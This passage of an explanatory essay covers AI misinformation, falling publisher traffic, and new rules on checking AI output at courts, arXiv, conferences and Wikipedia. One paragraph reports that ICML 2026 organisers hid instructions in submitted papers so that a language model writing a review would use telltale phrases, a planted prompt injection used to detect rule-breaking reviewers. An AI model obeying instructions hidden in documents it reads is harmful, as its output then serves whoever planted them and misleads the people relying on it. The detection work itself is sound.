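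Once people know that convincing fakes exist, their general doubt can make it easier to deny something true by dismissing real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend*. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that AI had created a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit. The crowd was real, and reporters had filmed it. A chatbot's mistake can also discredit real evidence without anybody lying, as happened when Grok and ChatGPT wrongly traced the Californian photographs to Afghanistan.

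Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published as *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants learned of real misconduct by politicians, then read responses the researchers had invented. Politicians kept more support by calling a written report misinformation than by apologising or staying silent, even among supporters of the other party. The same claim mostly failed when the evidence was a video.

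The denials did not reduce general trust in the media, so a politician may benefit from them without making people distrust everything. The result for video may not last, because the researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was widely available. Someone who knows that anyone can generate a realistic video in minutes has more reason to accept a denial. Checking then becomes more important, since the way to answer "that's fake" is to show who filmed the video and where.

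Distrust can also send people back to sources they consider reliable. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues report an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who were shown how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI images trusted news less, including that newspaper, but their daily visits to it rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscribers in this group were about a third less likely to have cancelled. These readers already had a serious newspaper to turn to when in doubt, and people without one might give up looking for reliable information.

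### What publishers lose

Those newspapers also supply much of what chatbots know about current events, and they are losing visitors. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat on hundreds of publishers. Their visits from Google Search fell 40 percent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as in the previous year. If the previous year's fall was 20 percent, publishers were left with about 48 percent of the search visits they had two years earlier.

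Individual companies report similar or larger losses. Ziff Davis, a large American publisher, said its organic Google referrals had most recently fallen by about 37 percent (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The owner of the *Daily Mail* told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, not an average, and the company wants the regulator to act. British publishers as a group lost much less at first. Reeves gives an average fall in referrals of 7.1 percent for the first half of 2025, with wide variation by subject.

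AI may not be responsible for all of this, because Google also changes how it ranks pages and interest in the news rises and falls. But Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which hid AI summaries from some users at random, showed that the summaries do reduce visits. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used Wikipedia's coverage of the same subjects in many languages to estimate that the summaries substantially reduced search visits to its English edition. Wikipedia sells no advertising, but it needs some readers to become editors, and a person who never opens an article won't notice a mistake in it.

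Publishers have partly made up for these losses. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct visits grew, as did visits from one page of a site to another. Search engines supplied 12 percent of page views for North American publishers in the third quarter of 2026, but Southern (2026) cautions in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share alone doesn't show that search sent fewer readers. If a site gets 15 visits from search and 85 from elsewhere, and visits from elsewhere rise to 110, search's share falls from 15 to 12 percent even though search still sends 15 visits.

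The visits that publishers lose may also be the least valuable, from people who wanted a single fact and would have left in seconds. None of these figures measures how many reporters have lost their jobs as a result. If many have, chatbots will have fewer reliable pages to retrieve, and sites like the *Beacon* will face less competition. Readers would also lose people who check claims, since it was journalists who uncovered the invented football match, the false references in South Africa's AI policy, and the *Beacon* itself.

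### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They wrote that more false content won't necessarily mislead more people, because falsehoods were already plentiful and most people show little interest in them. Making fakes more realistic adds little, since propagandists can already deceive people with a genuine photograph and a false caption. Messages tailored to each person have only small effects on what people think.

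Evidence that people see little false news supports the first point. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet, while news of all kinds made up about 14 percent. So about 1 percent of the news Americans consumed was fake. The researchers counted material from sites known for publishing falsehoods, so they would have missed errors in ordinary news or conversation.

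Evidence from elections since then mostly supports the sceptics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from elections in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39, such as when candidates used AI to translate speeches. They thought people could have produced material similar to the deceptive cases cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the technology that supplies it.

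These arguments are mainly about people who make false content and push it at an audience. They apply less well to a person who asks a chatbot a question and believes a mistaken answer, because that person went looking for information and wants the truth. For example, a voter who asks which candidates care about affordability isn't looking for propaganda and hasn't chosen to read a partisan website.

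The sceptics' reasoning still helps us judge how much harm an unchecked answer does. Most answers to simple questions are right, so most people who don't check them lose nothing. A voter who reads one biased answer about a candidate also has party loyalty, television and friends to go on, and NPR did not measure whether ChatGPT's answers changed any votes. The harm is likely to be greatest where voters have little else to go on, as in a city council race with no local newspaper, and researchers have the least evidence about such cases.

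## Which new rules have been tried, and do they work?

Courts, archives, conferences and websites have begun to specify who must check an AI's output and what happens if nobody does. In the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, a penalty raises *L*, the loss to a person who relies on a wrong answer, while better tools lower *c*, the time a check takes. Other rules ban AI text or require it to be identified so that readers can decide for themselves whether to rely on it.

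The effects of these rules are hard to measure because most are less than a year old and the models have changed in the meantime. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 test in which ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews and invented 55 percent of its citations. Given the same prompts, recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a citation. If invented references become less common after a conference starts rejecting papers for them, the decline can't be attributed to the rule alone.

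### Making the signer answerable

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida amended rule 2.515, which sets out what people promise when they sign a court document. Signers already promised that they had read the document, weren't filing it to cause delay and, to the best of their knowledge, had good grounds for it. Since June 15 they also promise that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." If this new promise is false, a judge can reprimand the signer, hold them in contempt or dismiss the case, among other sanctions, after giving them a chance to respond. The rule also applies to people without lawyers.

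The new promise leaves out the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge". Many lawyers caught citing invented cases thought the software had looked them up, and under the older promise they could at least argue that they had been sincere. Now an invented case makes the promise false whatever the signer believed, although a judge may still consider an honest mistake when choosing a penalty. The court did not define "accurately cited", which could mean only that the volume and page numbers are right, or also that the case supports what the brief claims.

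The amended rule does not mention AI. Several Florida circuits had required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court called those orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork of requirements, and it barred lower courts from imposing them. A lawyer who makes up a case now breaks the same rule as one who copies a made-up case from a chatbot. The drawback is that busy clerks can't use disclosures to decide which filings to look at first.

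Signing the promise doesn't make anyone check the filing. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate for AI-assisted filings, then dropped it after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for accuracy. Their objection was reasonable, because Judge Castel punished Mata's lawyers under a rule much older than ChatGPT. An explicit promise might remind a hurried lawyer to check. It will do less for people who represent themselves and have never heard of rule 2.515, unless courts also print the promise on the forms those people fill in.

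It is too early to know whether the rule works. Counting sanctions won't show whether it does, because judges with a clear rule may report more false citations even if filers submit fewer.

The preprint server arXiv chose a harsher penalty the same month. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. After the ban, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which the peer-review requirement applies only in some cases and typically ends after three papers.

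Co-authors usually share the blame, though arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a bad paper. It finds offenders through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) praised the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues found that before the penalty existed, arXiv's moderators caught only a fraction of hallucinated references.

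A severe penalty can work even if arXiv catches few offenders. Suppose it takes an author 20 minutes to look up 40 references, a ban would be as bad for the author as losing 100 hours of work, and arXiv catches one in five papers with invented references. An author who sees a 5 percent chance that the list contains an invented reference faces a 1 percent chance of a ban, an expected loss of one hour, so checking is worthwhile. But an author who puts the chance of an invented reference at one in a thousand expects to lose only about a minute and has little reason to check. Like the court sanctions, the ban mainly affects people who already know there is a risk.

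Moderators also have far more papers to examine. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. From October, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Dietterich said a fairly small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteers' time.

Monthly submissions kept growing, reaching 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, so the daily average barely rose, from about 1,345 to 1,355. Submissions had been growing by about 3 percent a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed this growth, but one month of data is too little to tell, and the total doesn't show whether moderators now have more time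 for each paper.

### Should one invented reference sink a paper?

Conferences have disagreed about how to handle citations of works that don't exist. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) requires authors to verify every citation. Reviewers for its 2026 conference noticed many references to nonexistent works, and the organisers rejected the papers containing them. Software then checked the final versions of papers that had passed peer review and been accepted. After people confirmed what it had flagged, the organisers rejected more than 100 of these papers too.

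EMNLP, another conference on language technology, has a stricter plan, according to GPTZero, which supplies the software. The software would check every entry in every bibliography, and senior committee members would examine whatever it flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection, and the authors may be unable to submit to the conference in 2026 or 2027.

The board of NeurIPS seemed less certain what to do about the 53 papers with invented references at its 2025 conference. A sarcastically titled post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), asks whether organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and how much one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

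Dietterich says that if authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one invented reference. It shows that nobody looked up that reference, but a different co-author may have run the experiments carefully. Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, nearly published an invented reference after trying to check every reference.

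The practical argument for strictness is better. An editor can't repeat the experiments but can find out in a minute whether a cited paper exists, so an invented reference is a warning sign that is easy to check. It will become less useful as authors learn to check their reference lists with software before submitting, because they will remove the invented works without necessarily reading the real ones.

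### Keeping AI text out

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline that forbids using language models to write or rewrite articles. The previous guideline covered only articles written from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and the great majority supported the change. Editors may still use a model to translate articles, or to suggest small improvements to their own writing if the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that even then, a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it.

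Wikipedia's guideline responds to a shortage of people to do the checking. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports of AI-related problems were overwhelming editors. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said that an AI agent can work around the clock and cause far more disruption than a person.

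Checking that references exist would not have been enough. Wiki Education, which helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, examined articles by its own participants that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7 percent of these articles cited invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them. An editor has to read the source to discover this, which takes much longer than searching for its title.

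Enforcement still depends on editors recognising AI text. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that detection is unreliable, that some people naturally write like a chatbot, and that AI text may survive on pages few editors watch. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it contains clear signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as references to works that don't exist. Administrators can apply this rule without guessing who or what wrote the page.

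The programming forum Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, because they were easy to produce and often wrong but looked right. The following May, the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop removing posts merely because they seemed to be AI-written, arguing that the moderators were suspending innocent people. Many moderators went on strike, and the two sides took about two months to reach an agreement.

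In *AI Rules?*, Travis Lloyd and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities and found that few mentioned AI, though the number that did more than doubled in about a year. Larger communities were more likely to have rules about AI.

LessWrong's March 2025 policy focuses on checking rather than authorship. Writers may use AI for help, but should spend at least a minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand. Moderators can't measure the time spent, but they can test a writer's understanding by asking them to explain a claim.

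ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, had two sets of rules for reviewers, one of which banned language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would lead a language model to use particular phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the rules they had explicitly agreed to. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers, about 2 percent of all submissions. An explicit promise evidently didn't stop hundreds of researchers, which is a reason to doubt that Florida's promise will do much unless somebody checks the filings. Reviewers can also look for the hidden instructions once they know about them.

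### Disclosure, and how to cite a chatbot

The machine-learning conference ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and holds them responsible for their contributions whether or not they used one. It based both rules on its existing code of ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions and not to make false claims. ICLR rejects papers that make extensive use of language models without disclosing it, and treats hallucinated references as an ethics violation by the authors. arXiv also requires disclosure.

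Colleagues think less of people who admit to using AI, so anyone who doesn't expect to be found out has a good reason not to disclose it. Typical disclosures are also not very informative. A reader who sees "We used ChatGPT to improve the text" can't tell whether ChatGPT supplied any of the references, or whether anyone opened them. Authors could more usefully declare which sources they had read, although that would also be hard to verify.

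Readers may also be unable to retrieve a chatbot exchange that a writer cites. Psychologists normally cite such sources, including telephone calls, as personal communications, but Timothy McAdoo (2023), in the American Psychological Association's *How to cite ChatGPT*, thought this unsuitable because no person is communicating. He recommended crediting the company as the author of the model and suggested putting the full text of a long answer in an appendix.

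The other main style guides have different rules for citing AI. The Modern Language Association advises writers not to list the AI as an author and to describe the prompt in place of a title. The *Chicago Manual of Style* tells writers to leave a chatbot conversation out of the bibliography unless they can provide a public link. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

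Several chatbots now let users share a conversation through a link, which partly solves the problem. If the writer in the speed-limit thread posted one, the opponent could read the prompt and confirm that ChatGPT gave the figure for road deaths. The link would stop working if the writer deleted the conversation. More importantly, like a screenshot, it would show only what ChatGPT answered, not whether the figure was correct. A careful writer would first find the city's accident figures and cite those, mentioning ChatGPT only as the tool used to find them.

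### Making checks cheaper

The *Lancet* audit recommended that publishers check references automatically before peer review. It also called for them to screen published papers and correct or retract any whose conclusions depended on invented references, CIDRAP reports. Psychology provides some evidence that such checks work. A program called statcheck recalculates the probabilities in a paper from the statistics reported beside them and flags mismatches. Michèle Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts used more than 7,000 articles to compare two journals that had introduced statcheck during peer review with two similar journals that hadn't. Mismatches fell considerably more in the journals that used it. The journals weren't chosen at random, so some of the difference could have another cause, but this is much better evidence than there is for most of the new AI rules.

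References are harder to check by machine than arithmetic, because a search can fail even when the work exists. Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references in research on teaching computer science were real works with faulty details or ordinary irregularities. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Badalova and Mayr found that the tools they tested wrongly flagged many real references, so they advise people to confirm every result. They also warn against using AI-text detectors to check references, since those detectors don't look up whether a reference exists.

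False alarms waste the least time if authors run the software themselves. Suppose it flags 15 real references in a list of 40. An editor would have to search for all 15, while an author who has read them would recognise most of them immediately. The author is also the only person who can easily replace an invented reference with the intended work. Sigurðsson points out that arXiv has plenty of tools to choose from, but that testing and installing each one takes a lot of work, and the tools soon become outdated as models and users change.

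Some research tools prevent most invented references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools like Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He found that these tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code rather than the model. They still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support.

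Showing the supporting passage only partly helps with this. *Verifiable by Construction* found that nearly all the quotations GPT-5 mini supplied for its medical claims were genuine, but that they fully supported only 78 percent of the claims by the paper's strict standard. For example, a model might claim that a drug is safe for pregnant women and quote a sentence saying that it is safe for adults. The reader can find the quotation at once but still has to notice that it doesn't mention pregnancy.

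The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on court decisions that discuss invented cases, and try not to link the false citations to anything. Lexis had labelled 889 decisions by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, and planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the case, the quotation or the holding was false. These measures protect readers who come across a false citation after a court has dealt with it, but not the judge who first received it.

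### Teaching people to leave the page

For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and judged it by its design, its "About" page or its references. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It helps with sites like the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, whose own pages described it as a local news outlet.

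People can learn to read laterally quite quickly. Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading on the open Internet*, tested six 50-minute lessons in government classes across an American school district. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. Jessica Brodsky and colleagues (2021) got a similar result with 230 college students, who became more likely to read laterally and to judge sources correctly. Both studies compared existing classes instead of assigning each student at random. They also tested students only on exercises in which a teacher had asked them to evaluate something. Outside class, the main obstacle may be that people don't think to check, or don't think it's worth the time.

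Searching can also mislead people. In experiments published by Kevin Aslett and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, participants who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them, by about 19 percent in the first experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Copying a false article's headline into a search engine tends to bring up other sites repeating the story. In lateral reading, people look up the source as well as the claim, but they still depend on someone reliable having written about it.

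Lateral reading is harder to apply to an AI answer, because looking up OpenAI won't reveal much about a particular figure for road deaths. A reader has to find the page the figure came from and investigate that, or search for the figure in sources the chatbot didn't use. These trials tested how students check websites, so they don't show how well students would check AI answers this way.

### Proofs that a computer can check

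Mathematicians can accept a result without trusting whoever produced it by having a computer check the proof. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (*New York Times*, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

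The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions on three switches each, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The task is to decide whether any setting satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Cleverer methods are faster, but according to the hypothesis, there is some constant *d* greater than zero for which no method can always finish within about 2^(*dn*) steps. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that no such constant exists.

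To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in its formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a professor or a chatbot proposed it. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer, and the kernel examines every step each time, unlike a reader who follows one footnote in a hundred.

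People still have to judge whether the formal theorem means what its authors claim. Compare two statements about 3-SAT:

- There is a fast program that gives the right answer for every puzzle.
- For every puzzle, there is a fast program that gives the right answer.

The first would be a spectacular result, but the second is trivial. The answer to any one puzzle is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will get it right. Lean would accept a correct proof of the second, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the first.

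The definitions need the same care. If the formal definition of a "step" let a program multiply a pair of billion-digit numbers in one step, the program could do an enormous amount of work in what counts as a few steps. People also need to confirm that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions or a placeholder for a missing part, which Lean can list on request. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine, and they can run the proof through a separately written checker.

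These tasks are much smaller than reading the whole proof. The theorem and its definitions may fill a few pages while the proof runs to thousands of lines, so many specialists can examine the part that requires judgement. But passing the check doesn't mean the result is useful. A method can be faster than every exponential-time method on large enough puzzles and still be slower than existing software on any puzzle that people need to solve.

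Similar checks could work for some everyday claims. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, that a percentage follows from two numbers, or that a piece of code passes its tests. Some cameras attach a digital signature to each picture. Software can use the signature to check whether anybody has altered the file since, but not whether somebody staged the scene.

In the speed-limit thread, the writer could attach the city's published table and a one-line calculation. If the table listed 30 road deaths in the year before the new limit and 20 in the year after, software could confirm both numbers and the one-third drop. This would settle where the figure came from, and ChatGPT's reliability would no longer matter. The opponent could still ask whether the police counted people who died in hospital weeks later, and whether the year before had been unusually bad. With numbers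 this small, deaths could easily fall by ten by chance.
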